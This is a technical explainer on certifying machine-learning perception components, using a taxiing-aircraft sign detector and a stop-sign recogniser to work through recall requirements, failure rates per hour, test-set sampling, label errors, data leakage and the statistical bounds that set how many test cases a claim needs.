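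The same calculation gives the recall for stricter objectives. Suppose the detector's share of the budget stayed the same in a level C version, whose objective is a hundred times stricter. The limit would be 2 in a million encounters, and the tolerable miss probability would fall only to about 0.06. For level B, with a limit of 2 in 100 million, it would be about 0.03. Between the original objective and level B, the acceptable failure probability shrinks by a factor of 10,000, while the minimum recall rises from about 0.88 to 0.97. A safety engineer should be suspicious of this result, because nearly all of the improvement comes from combining twelve images, and it disappears if the network tends to miss a sign in all twelve for the same reason.

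Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a much higher miss probability of 0.19 and required only five detections for a confirmation. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution, which engineers often use for rare events with many opportunities to happen. Here there are only twelve images and a miss is not rare, so a Poisson distribution gives some probability to an impossible thirteen misses. Pai finds their justification weak, though he notes that they acknowledged the binomial distribution is more precise.

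With their values, the binomial sum gives a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000 per encounter, twice the limit. With a threshold of five detections, the network could miss at most 17% of sign images. Most of the difference between 0.124 and 0.19 therefore comes from the lower threshold, and less of it comes from the choice of distribution than one might infer from Pai's criticism.

### From errors per use to failures per hour

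Safety objectives are usually probabilities per hour, while testers measure errors per image or per object. To get from one to the other, the developer needs to know how often the component has to do its job:

failures per hour = failure probability per demand × demands per hour

Delseny and colleagues give the example of a model that gets one obstacle in 1,000 wrong. In a city, a car might have to recognise one obstacle every minute, which gives 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 failures per hour, or about one every 17 hours. In the countryside, the same car might have to recognise one an hour, so the same model would fail 0.001 times per hour, or once every 1,000 hours, which is a sixtieth of the city rate.

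To limit failures to one in 100,000 hours, a developer would need an error rate of 1 in 100,000 obstacles in the countryside and 1 in 6 million in the city. A requirement for the model is therefore incomplete unless it states the number of demands per hour that the developer assumed. An average over all drivers could also understate the risk for some vehicles. If the fleet spent half its time in each setting, it would average about 0.03 failures per hour, but a taxi that never left the city would have twice as many.

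The sign detector receives only half a demand per flight hour (two signs in four hours). At that rate, a miss probability of 0.1 per image would lead to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ missed alerts per flight hour, well within the 10⁻³ allowed for the alert as a whole.

The error rate and the demand rate must refer to the same event. A car's camera may take fifty images of one pedestrian as the car approaches, but as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a system that tracks objects doesn't generally need to detect them in every image. The car needs to recognise the pedestrian in time, so it makes sense to count the whole approach as one demand. Someone who multiplied the sign detector's error rate per image by the number of signs per hour would get 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 failures per flight hour, which is 2,000 times too high. The opposite mistake, counting each of the fifty images as a separate success, is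 more dangerous because it can make a model look very reliable even if it never recognises certain pedestrians.

### A metric that matches the harm

With the wrong metric, a developer could choose the more dangerous of two models in good faith. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each receive 10,000 images, 100 of which contain one pedestrian:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 50 | 2 |
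| False alarms | 10 | 98 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| F₁ score | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| F₂ score | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Model A has the better accuracy, although it misses half of the pedestrians. Pedestrians are so rare in the data that its 48 additional misses lower its accuracy less than the other model's 88 additional false alarms lower that model's. In a million images with the same 100 pedestrians, both models could have an accuracy above 99.9%.

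The F₁ score in the table combines precision and recall with equal weight, and it barely separates the two models. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more general version for cases where recall is β times as important as precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 2, Model B scores clearly higher. But somebody has to choose β, and no safety objective specifies its value. Any combined score also lets good precision make up for poor recall. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that a safety requirement would usually set a minimum for each. They leave open whether trading one for the other should be allowed above those minimums.

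Separate minimums fit better with how safety engineers treat harm. Delseny and colleagues classify a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and an unnecessary emergency stop as major. Under the aviation objectives, the acceptable probability of a major failure is 10,000 times that of a catastrophic one. Engineers can't check either limit from an F score, but they can trace recall and the false alarm rate each to its own limit.

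Developers can also take harm into account during training, which adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how bad its errors are. Delseny and colleagues discuss a proposal to include the harm of each error in the loss, so that training favors the model with the lowest expected harm. They note that aviation instead considers severity and probability separately. Expected harm is an average, so a large drop in harmless false alarms could outweigh a few more deaths, depending on the numbers assigned to each. Weighting the loss may well produce a better model, but the developer still has to check each kind of error against its own limit.

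A different metric makes sense if the system can do something safe when the model is unsure, such as slowing down an autonomous car. The dangerous errors are then the ones the model makes with high confidence (here the model's own score for an answer, not the confidence level of a statistical test). Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using two rates. The *remaining error rate* is the share of all inputs on which the model is confident and wrong, and the *remaining accuracy rate* is the share on which it is confident and right. Both are needed because a model that was never confident would have a remaining error rate of zero, but the car would hardly move. On a fairly limited set of German traffic sign images, some methods for measuring confidence gave a remaining error rate below 0.1% and a remaining accuracy rate above 80%. They judged that the results would need to improve a great deal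 before such a system was safe enough.

Even recall depends on what counts as finding an object. A detector draws a box around each object, and testers usually compare it with the correct box by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule accepts values of 0.5 or more. A box that is 41% too wide and 41% too tall barely passes, and so does a box of the right size that is shifted by 18% of its width and 18% of its height. For the taxiing aircraft, a badly placed box around a real "No Entry" sign would still be enough to warn the crew. Steering a car around a cyclist requires a more precise position, so a recall of 0.95 under this rule could overstate how often the detector locates cyclists well enough.

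An average over images can hide objects that the detector rarely detects. Suppose a detector finds nine in ten signs in 99% of their images, but finds the remaining tenth in only 10% of theirs. Its overall recall is 0.90, which meets the requirement, yet the aircraft would almost never get a warning at one sign in ten. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a measure from object tracking that would reveal this problem. It counts an object as "mostly lost" if the system tracked it for less than 20% of the time it was in view. For the braking system, testers could simply report the share of signs that the component failed to confirm, which is the quantity that the safety budget limits.

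### False alarms and other omissions

Pai's calculation covers only encounters with a real sign. He assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for one, that the camera works perfectly, and that the data arrive complete and in order. He leaves out the function that applies the brakes. He leaves robustness for later work, for which he suggests dividing the permitted error of 0.124 between ordinary misses and misses caused by abnormal images. If fog and dirt on the lens took up 0.03, for example, only about 0.09 would be left for everything else, and a network with a miss rate of 0.1 under normal conditions would no longer be good enough.

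He acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for false positives. For example, lowering the confirmation threshold makes it easier to confirm a real sign, but it also makes it easier for a few false detections to set off an alert.

To put rough numbers on this, suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images without one, as in the earlier test of 1,000 images. The aircraft taxis for ten minutes per flight, which is about 500 separate windows of twelve images, and false detections in different images are independent. The binomial sum then gives:

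| Detections needed for confirmation | Highest tolerable miss probability per image | False alerts per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.0014 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.00006 |

Unnecessary and missing alerts belong to the same failure condition, which has an objective of 0.001 per flight hour. With this network, the original study's threshold of five would produce more than twenty times the acceptable number of false alerts, and pilots might well start to ignore them. Pai's threshold of six would still produce slightly too many. A threshold of seven would make false alerts rare enough but would require a recall of about 0.92. At that threshold, a network with a recall of exactly 0.9 would fail to confirm a sign in about 5 of every 10,000 encounters, more than twice the limit.

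## Collecting and checking the test data

The sign detector's required recall, whether 0.9 or 0.92, applies to the signs that aircraft will pass in service. A poor sample of those signs can make the detector look better or worse than it is, so most of the work takes place before anyone runs the network on a test image.

### Listing the conditions

The developer first lists everything about the surroundings, the camera and the aircraft's movement that could change the network's answers. Each parameter needs a range and an expected share of the sign encounters. With made-up shares, part of the list could look like this:

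| Parameter | Values and expected share of sign encounters |
|---|---|
| Light | full daylight 80%, low sun 8%, dusk 12% |
| Weather | dry 90%, rain 8%, snow 2% |
| Camera lens | clean 95%, wet or dirty 5% |
| Taxi speed | up to 10 knots 30%, 10 to 20 knots 50%, 20 to 30 knots 20% |
| Airport | large 70%, small 30% |

The developer can get many of these shares from weather records and flight schedules, but has to count encounters rather than hours. If it snows for 4% of the year but mostly at night, when the detector is outside its domain, snow will affect far fewer than 4% of encounters.

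How often each condition occurs doesn't determine how often they occur together. If low sun and rain were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.64% of encounters (8% of 8%). But rain clouds usually hide the sun, although low sun on a wet lens just after a shower is quite plausible. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year research project for EASA, quotes EASA's definition of the operational design domain. Under this definition, the domain includes each parameter's range and distribution, and the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

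EASA also defines three kinds of unusual conditions. An *edge case* is rare in one parameter, such as snow. A *corner case* is a rare combination of at least two, such as dusk and a dirty lens. An *outlier* lies outside the range of at least one parameter. For the sign detector, an image taken at night would be an outlier. The test set should include edge and corner cases. Outliers belong in separate tests of what happens when the aircraft leaves the domain.

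Developers have had little help writing such a list. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them. They propose five steps. Engineers describe how people will use the system, tabulate the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and identify the functions the learned component performs. From these results, they derive a more detailed table for the component, then use it to help choose the model's inputs. They can trace entries in the second table back to the first, as objective DA-03 requires.

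The two tables are easy to confuse because carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions of the whole system. EASA calls those the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for the conditions of the component. A list borrowed from a car project may therefore be too coarse for selecting images.

Werner and colleagues tried their method on a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft and obtained a more detailed description than earlier ones for the same task. This is a fairly easy case, because such a system works with a few numbers such as distance and speed, whereas a camera can record far more than anyone could list. Each parameter added to make the description more detailed also multiplies the number of combinations to test.

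### Complete or representative

EASA considers a data set complete if it covers the domain "sufficiently", and the applicant's own data requirements define what is sufficient. The applicant therefore has to decide how many snow images are enough. The MLEAP Consortium compares this definition with the one in ISO/IEC 25012, a general standard on data quality, under which data are complete if the records have values for all the expected attributes. A table of 10,000 summer images with no empty cells would be complete under the ISO definition, but not under EASA's if the applicant's requirements call for snow images.

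A complete test set whose conditions are not in their real proportions can give a badly wrong average. Suppose a developer wants good coverage of bad weather and collects 300 sign images in each kind:

| Weather | Share in operation | Test images | Missed signs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Rain | 8% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Snow | 2% | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 100% | 900 | 156 | 17.3% |

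A miss rate of 17.3% means a recall of about 0.83, and the developer would reject the network. But that average applies to an airport where it snows a third of the time. In the expected operation, the network would miss about 3.4% of sign images, for a recall of nearly 0.97. To apply the test results to service, the developer has to weight the miss rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in operation.

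The mistake can also make the network look better than it is. A team that collected all its images in dry weather would measure a miss rate of 2% and not know that the network misses 40% of signs in snow.

A random sample of 900 images would avoid the wrong average, but only about 18 would show snow. With a true miss rate of 40%, the network could easily miss between 4 and 11 of those, so the measured miss rate for snow could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The practical solution is to collect a random sample to measure the overall miss rate and a second sample with extra images of rare conditions, which the team analyses separately. Developers face a similar conflict with training data. The MLEAP Consortium notes that they have to add rare cases for the model to learn them properly. Keeping two samples works better for testing because the team doesn't have to combine them.

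### Writing the sampling plan

In a sampling plan, the developer decides in advance what data to collect, how to select it and when to discard it. The number of cases required depends on the claim the test has to support, which the next section covers.

For the sign detector, the natural unit to sample is an encounter with a sign, because twelve images of the same sign are nearly identical. The team could choose flights at random from a year's schedules and keep every encounter on those flights. If it sent out a test aircraft whenever a crew was free, it would probably collect many encounters from dry weekday mornings. For the second sample, the team would deliberately wait for snow.

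The team should record the weather, the light, the speed and the other parameters on its list for each encounter. If the files contain only images, nobody can check later whether the data include snow at dusk. The MLEAP Consortium also says that data must be up to date to be representative. If half of the airports have replaced their signs with brighter ones since the team took its pictures, the pictures no longer show faint and clear signs in the right proportions.

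The rules for discarding images need particular care. In the MLEAP project, researchers ran Cleanlab, a free program for finding problems in data, on photographs of damaged aircraft. The program marked 35 of the 522 test images of dents as blurry, according to the project's slides, which EASA (2024) presented at a conference that July. The inspection system's domain included photographs with an acceptable amount of blur, so a tester would have to compare each marked image with the limit and keep those within it. A safe general rule is to discard an image only for a reason unrelated to the model's answer, such as a fault in recording equipment that the product won't have.

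### Counting combinations

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed values that occur in the data. A test set with images in dry weather, rain and snow covers all three values for weather, even if every snow image shows full daylight. Testing all combinations would close this gap, but their number grows very quickly. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million.

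Covering all pairs of values, as EASA expects, takes much less work than covering every combination of all ten parameters. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. A single image has one value for each parameter, so it covers 45 of these combinations.

| Coverage goal | Combinations to cover | Smallest conceivable number of cases |
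|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every group of three | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Covering every pair takes somewhat more than 25 cases, because some pairs have to appear more than once, but a few dozen well-chosen cases are enough. A simulator can produce exactly those cases. At a real airport, the team has to take the conditions that occur, but it can count how many of the 1,125 pairs its data includes. If the data includes 1,080 of them, pair coverage is 96%.

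Some of the missing pairs may be impossible, such as fresh snow on the ground at 30°C, and the team can remove them from the count if it records why. The MLEAP project tested a search method for finding the other gaps, which reports each one in its most general form. If no image shows snow at dusk, the search lists "snow at dusk" once, rather than once for every taxi speed and airport. The user chooses how many examples a combination needs to count as covered. According to EASA's slides, the result depends on this threshold, and the method works best for a few parameters with distinct categories.

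The value of high coverage depends on how complete the list of parameters is. If nobody thought to list reflections from wet paint, a test set could cover every pair of parameter values and still contain no images with such reflections.

### Comparing the data with the real world

The team checks whether a sample is representative by comparing its proportions with those expected in operation. Two trials by the MLEAP Consortium show that this comparison can easily go wrong. In the first, a model had to transcribe recorded radio calls between pilots and air traffic controllers.

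| Speakers | Recordings by women | Reference figure for women |
|---|---|---|
| All roles | 25.3% | 4.9% |
| Pilots | 5.6% | about 5% |
| Controllers | 49.5% | 20% |

The data contain too many women, but only among the controllers, and the team would not know this without the separate rows. The fivefold excess in the first row is an overestimate because the 4.9% is a worldwide figure for pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians together, and technicians seldom appear on these recordings. If 5% of the pilots and 20% of the controllers in this data set were women, women would account for about 12% of the recordings. The researchers could not complete the check for accents because they found no figures on how often each accent occurs in aviation.

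In the second trial, the researchers sorted about 94 million entries of collision avoidance data by the distance between two aircraft, using categories they had chosen themselves. Nearly 95% of the entries fell into the "safe" category, and another category was empty. The researchers concluded that they had drawn the boundaries badly, but they declined to redraw them to suit the data because they thought the boundaries should come from experts in the application. A developer who adjusts the categories after seeing the counts can make almost any data set look balanced.

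The researchers present both trials as demonstrations of a method, not as judgments of the data. Still, they say that getting reliable information about the real distribution is one of the main difficulties in the field. A team that doesn't know how often it snows, for example, can't find out by examining its own images more closely.

### When the labels are wrong

Testers count an answer as wrong when it differs from the label, but people sometimes mislabel images. A few wrong labels can make the measured error rate unreliable for a very good model, though they hardly matter for one that errs on one image in ten.

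Suppose a network gives the wrong answer on 1 in 1,000 images, and 1 in 100 labels is wrong. In a test with 100,000 images, the network makes 100 mistakes and 1,000 labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, one of the network's mistakes coincides with a wrong label and looks correct. Of the 99,900 correct answers, 999 have wrong labels and look like mistakes. The testers count 99 + 999 = 1,098 failures, or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

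Let e be the model's true error rate, q the label error rate and m the measured rate of disagreement. For yes-or-no labels,

m = e · (1 − q) + (1 − e) · q, and therefore e = (m − q) / (1 − 2q)

With m = 0.01098 and q = 0.01, the formula gives the correct value, e = 0.001. But the developer doesn't know q exactly. If experts rechecked 10,000 labels and found 100 errors, the label error rate could still be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.2%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 1,000, so the developer can't use the formula to tell whether the model meets a requirement of 1 in 1,000.

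*Double labelling* reduces the number of labelling errors. Two people label every image without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles any disagreements. If the first two each mislabel 1% of the images independently, they disagree on about 1,980 of the 100,000 and are both wrong on about 10. The third person sees the most difficult images and might mislabel 5% of them, which adds 99 errors. About 109 wrong labels would then remain instead of 1,000. But the network makes only 100 mistakes, so the testers would still count about twice as many failures as there really are.

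The calculation also assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes, but both may overlook the same faint sign in the haze. Sources other than the image can help catch these shared mistakes. An airport map and the aircraft's recorded position, for example, can establish that a sign was there even if nobody can see it in the picture. For a model that reads medical scans, a tissue sample can provide a similar check.

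Experts can also review every image on which the network and the label disagree. In the example, they would check 1,098 images and find the network's 99 real mistakes among them. A review limited to apparent failures can only lower the failure count, so the experts should not know which answer came from the network. They should also recheck a random sample of the images on which the network and the label agree, because a network trained on labels by the same people may have learned their mistakes. If it repeated a tenth of the 1,000 labelling errors, 100 real failures would be counted as correct answers.

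Labels also need enough detail for the analysis. If a label records only that an image contains a sign, nobody can calculate the miss rate for signs half covered by snow.

### Keeping test data out of training

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during development. This happens when the same image is in both the training and test sets, but splitting images at random can be almost as bad. Suppose a developer has twelve images of each encounter with a sign and assigns each one at random, with an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to testing. For an image in the test set, the chance that none of the other eleven went into training is 0.2¹¹, or about 1 in 49 million, so practically every sign in the test set will also appear in the training set.

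The remedy is to keep related images together. How large each group has to be depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | Keep together when splitting |
|---|---|
| The detector works on new flights at the airports in the training data | All images from one flight |
| The detector works at new airports | All images from one airport |
| The scan reader works for new patients at the same hospitals | All scans of one patient |
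| The scan reader works at new hospitals | All scans from one hospital |

Splitting the data by flight can still put the same sign, with the same building behind it, in both the training and test sets. That's acceptable if the aircraft will only use the airports in the data. A developer who wants approval for every airport in Europe needs test airports the network has never seen, where its recall will probably be lower.

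Preparation steps can also cause leakage. Developers often enlarge their data by adding altered copies of images, such as darker or slightly rotated ones. If they make the copies before splitting the data, a rotated copy of a test image can end up in the training set. A smaller leak occurs if they adjust the training data using the average brightness of all images, including the test images.

Software can help find copies. In the photographs of dents, Cleanlab found 143 near-duplicates among 3,659 training images and 5 among the 522 test images. These counts cover each set separately, so to detect leakage the team also has to compare the test images with the training images.

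### What simulated images can support

A simulator can produce snow at any time of year, and its labels are exact because the program placed the sign. It also lets engineers change one thing at a time. They might lower the sun five degrees at a time, with the rest of the scene unchanged, to find the angle at which the network starts to miss the sign. Simulated images are therefore good for filling gaps in coverage and finding the causes of errors.

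Simulated images are much weaker evidence than real ones of how often the detector will fail in service. The simulator's builders chose what the scenes look like and how often each occurs, and a network may react to small differences from real images that no human would notice. Before using simulated images to estimate the failure rate, the developer has to show that the network behaves the same way on them as on real ones.

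Comparing average results is not enough, because the network can miss different signs in the real and simulated images. Suppose the team recreates 200 real sign images in the simulator and the network misses 20 signs in each set, for a recall of 0.9 both times. If the network misses both the real sign and its recreation in only 4 cases, that is hardly more than the 2 expected by chance, and the simulator doesn't reproduce whatever makes the network fail. With 17 such cases, the team would have a good reason to trust the simulator under those conditions.

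The comparison must include the product's own camera, with its noise and blur. The team must repeat it for each important condition, because a simulator that handles rain well may still draw snow badly. However, developers most want to simulate the conditions for which they have the fewest real images to compare. Even a mainly simulated snow test still needs some real snow images, and the developer should report the real and simulated results separately.

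The MLEAP Consortium excluded the generation of artificial data from its project. It reviewed the literature and found no generation method that stood out as also providing a way to assess completeness or representativeness.

### The methods MLEAP tried, and the missing tools

The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It found more than 80 methods for assessing data, selected about 20 and reported trials of nine approaches. Partly because it had limited time, it gave priority to methods that were easy to test as well as relevant, so the methods it rejected are not necessarily bad.

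| Approach | What an engineer does with it | Experience in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Compresses many measurements into a plot and looks for gaps | Readable, but hard to turn into instructions for collecting data |
| Graph-based search | Lists combinations with too few examples | Best for a few parameters with distinct categories |
| Entropy | Measures how varied the images or classes are | A coarse first look |
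| Similarity between samples | Compares recordings through numerical summaries | None of four kinds of summary captured the meaning of speech |
| Cleanlab | Finds likely label errors, outliers and near-duplicates | Useful for classification, but needs a mature model |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of a network respond to the data | Requires access to the inside of the network |
| Feature space characterisation | Checks how evenly classes fill the model's internal representation | Clearer for handwritten digits than for aircraft damage |
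| Completeness ratios | Counts missing values | No trial on the aviation data |
| Risk-based comparison | Compares groups in the data with the real population | Suits any data, but depends on experts |

When the researchers added altered copies to the aircraft damage photographs, the points in their plot became denser but spread over a smaller area. EASA's slides present this as a gain in completeness and a loss of representativeness. One might argue the reverse under EASA's definitions, because completeness concerns how much of the domain the data cover, and more copies of the same dents don't cover any more of it.

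The main gap is that hardly any tools exist specifically for assessing completeness or representativeness, so engineers have to infer both using programs made for other purposes. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence them but found no method that could isolate the effect of even a few. Tools for classification are reasonably good, but those for other tasks, such as transcribing speech, are much less developed. The consortium concluded that every combination of task and data needs its own set of methods, and that nobody should rely on a single method.

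The consortium recommends checking data before training, against the operational design domain, and again after training, using the model's behaviour. The checks after training suit training data better than test data, and the consortium warns that using a model to examine data must not compromise the independence of the test set.

### Accepting and freezing the test set

Before accepting the test set, someone other than the model's developers should compare it with the sampling plan. Under objective DM-07, EASA expects such checks both during the data work and at the end. For the sign detector, the reviewer would need at least the proportion of each condition, the list of uncovered pairs, the results of the label check and a search for test images that resemble training images. The reviewer should also see how many images the team discarded and why.

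The test set for aircraft damage included 522 photographs of dents but only three of lightning strikes. A reviewer could accept this set for a claim about dents, but three photographs are far too few to support a claim about lightning damage.

Once the test set is accepted, the team freezes it. The team can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, and store it with the date and a list of the people who have access. The model's developers should not have access.

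Somebody may find a wrong label after the test. The team can correct it using a rule it wrote beforehand, and should report the result with and without the correction. If the team discovers that the test data are missing an entire condition, it can collect more images under the original plan, but it should keep the old ones, including those the network got wrong.

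## How many test cases a claim needs

The size of the frozen test set limits what the developer can claim. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, proposes that the authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability, because engineering alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Given that limit and a confidence level, anyone can calculate how many cases the test needs before it begins.

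The calculations treat each case as an independent trial that the component passes or fails. The team draws cases at random from the operational profile, so each has the same failure probability p, whatever the results of the other cases. Consecutive images of the same sign are not independent, and the next section covers how to handle them.

### Tests without a failure

A component with failure probability p passes one case with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails on 1% of cases, it will pass 100 in a row 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 cases is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

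For stronger evidence, the team chooses n so that a component at the limit would rarely get a perfect score. Let α be the highest acceptable chance of this happening, so that 1 − α is the confidence level. Then (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the failure probability | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
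|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many cases, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. A limit of one in a billion would take about three billion cases. A section below covers this problem.

The middle column is always close to 3 divided by the limit, a pattern called the *rule of three*. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n cases without a failure support a limit of about 3/n. For 90% or 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3 or 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula over the rule of three for small medical trials because the formula lets researchers choose the confidence level.

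According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that nobody observed in the clinical trials, and the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975. The rule can give strange results for small trials. If 30 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, it gives a limit of 3/30, or 10%, though the true rate may be far lower. The limit is roughly the highest rate that the data can't rule out, not an estimate of the rate.

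Showing with 95% confidence that the sign detector meets the limit of 2 failed confirmations in 10,000 encounters would take 14,978 encounters without a failure. At two signs per flight, that is about 7,500 flights.

### What 95% confidence means

The confidence level and the failure limit are both percentages, and people often mix them up. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for testing control programs that learned by trial and error, explains the difference. The confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample, while the failure limit is how much risk the operator will tolerate. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% strengthens the evidence but does not change the component.

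After 299 cases without a failure, a developer can claim a failure probability below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. This means that a component with a failure probability of 1 in 100 or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 cases. That chance comes from which cases the team happened to draw. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) defines the guarantee for ordinary software in the same way, with the probability taken over the random samples and any randomness in the procedure itself.

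A confidence level of 95% does not mean that the component has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 components. Some are bad and fail on 1 in 100 cases, and the rest are good and fail on 1 in 10,000. Each is tested on 299 cases and passes if it has no failures.

| Bad components among the 1,000 | Bad ones that pass | Good ones that pass | Share of passing components that are bad |
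|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 45 | 97 | 31% |
| 100 | 5 | 873 | 0.6% |

Both rows use the same test and confidence level. In the first row, nearly a third of the components that pass are bad, because so many of the components tested were bad. The confidence level alone doesn't determine this share, which also depends on the proportion of bad components among those tested.

The guarantee also covers only the conditions that the test cases represent.

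### When some cases fail

A test of 299 cases can support a claim of 99% success only if every case passes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for a language model that has to read every event in a long record correctly. With 299 correct records out of 299, the researchers can claim a success rate of at least 99.003%, but a single failure lowers that to 98.4%. To allow one failure and still claim 99%, they need 473 records.

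These figures come from the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which two statisticians published in 1934. If the component fails k of n cases, the bound is the value of p that satisfies

sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures, from the same binomial distribution as in the calculation for twelve images. If p were any higher, the probability of k or fewer failures would be below α. For k = 0 the sum is just (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the formula for tests without a failure.

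| Failures tolerated | Cases for a limit of 1 in 100 | Highest measured failure rate that passes | Cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | about 7,750 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | about 10,510 |

All the plans in a column support the same claim at 95% confidence. Larger tests can pass with a measured failure rate closer to the limit because chance affects their results less.

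Many textbooks instead calculate an interval from the measured failure rate r as r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n). With no failures, r and the width of the interval are both zero, which would mean that ten successful cases prove a component perfect. GS and colleagues reject this formula for safety claims because the interval contains the true rate less often than stated when failure rates are close to zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound holds at least as often as stated for any number of cases.

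### The stop-sign example

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how many mistakes a traffic sign recogniser may make in a test. The component detects stop signs in camera images. If it misses one without warning the rest of the system, the car might drive across the intersection without stopping. The acceptable probability of such a miss is 0.002 per image with a stop sign. To show with 99.99% confidence that the component meets this limit, a test on 100,000 images with stop signs must produce fewer than 149 such misses. The test doesn't need images without stop signs because the requirement concerns only misses.

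The cutoff follows from the binomial distribution. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of the 100,000 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. The probability that it would miss 148 or fewer is about 0.00007, below the permitted error probability of 0.0001. An exact calculation would also allow 149 misses (0.000095), but not 150 (0.00013).

At 95% confidence, the component could miss 176 images. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% lowers that number by only 28, to 148, because chance has little effect on the miss rate measured over 100,000 images. A result of 148 misses supports a limit of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence and also one of about 0.17% at 95%, so the developer has to report both the limit and the confidence level.

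The figure of 149 assumes perfect labels and that nobody uses the component outside its domain. Kläs and colleagues also work out stricter limits for when these assumptions fail. They assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss and the component fails every time somebody uses it outside the domain, for example by driving a car approved for German signs into France.

| What the limit must also cover | Highest miss probability the test may leave open | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
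|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0020 | 148 |
| Use outside the domain, 0.05% of the time | 0.0015 | about 106 |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of images | 0.0010 | 63 |
| Both | 0.0005 | about 25 |

The last row allows only a sixth as many misses as the first. If a component misses 100 images, cleaning up the labels might help its developer more than collecting more images.

A monitor that flags doubtful answers could raise the permitted miss probability. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues count on only 30% because 200 misses are a small sample for 99.99% confidence. With perfect labels, the permitted miss probability then rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021. The argument now depends on two statistical bounds, each with an error probability of 0.0001, so the joint confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 99.98%, though the difference hardly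 matters here.

### Why the braking system needs 26,393 images, or far fewer

Pai calculates the size of the sign detector's test with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. For a tolerance ε and an error probability α, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

The network may miss at most 12.4% of sign images in operation and at most 10% in the test, which leaves a gap of 0.024. Pai uses half of this gap as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets α to 0.001. The required number of images is therefore ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393.

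He set the test's error probability, which is the chance of drawing a misleading sample, at 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This match is a convention. The objective limits how often the detector fails to confirm a sign while the aircraft is taxiing, so it does not determine the error probability of the test.

With the full gap of 0.024 as the tolerance ε, the formula gives 6,599 images. Halving the tolerance requires about four times as many, 26,393, because ε is squared. The smaller test shows that the true miss rate is below 12.4% only if the measured rate is 10% or lower, and a network with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would exceed that by chance about half the time. With the larger test, the testers could accept any measured rate up to 11.2%, and the same network would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

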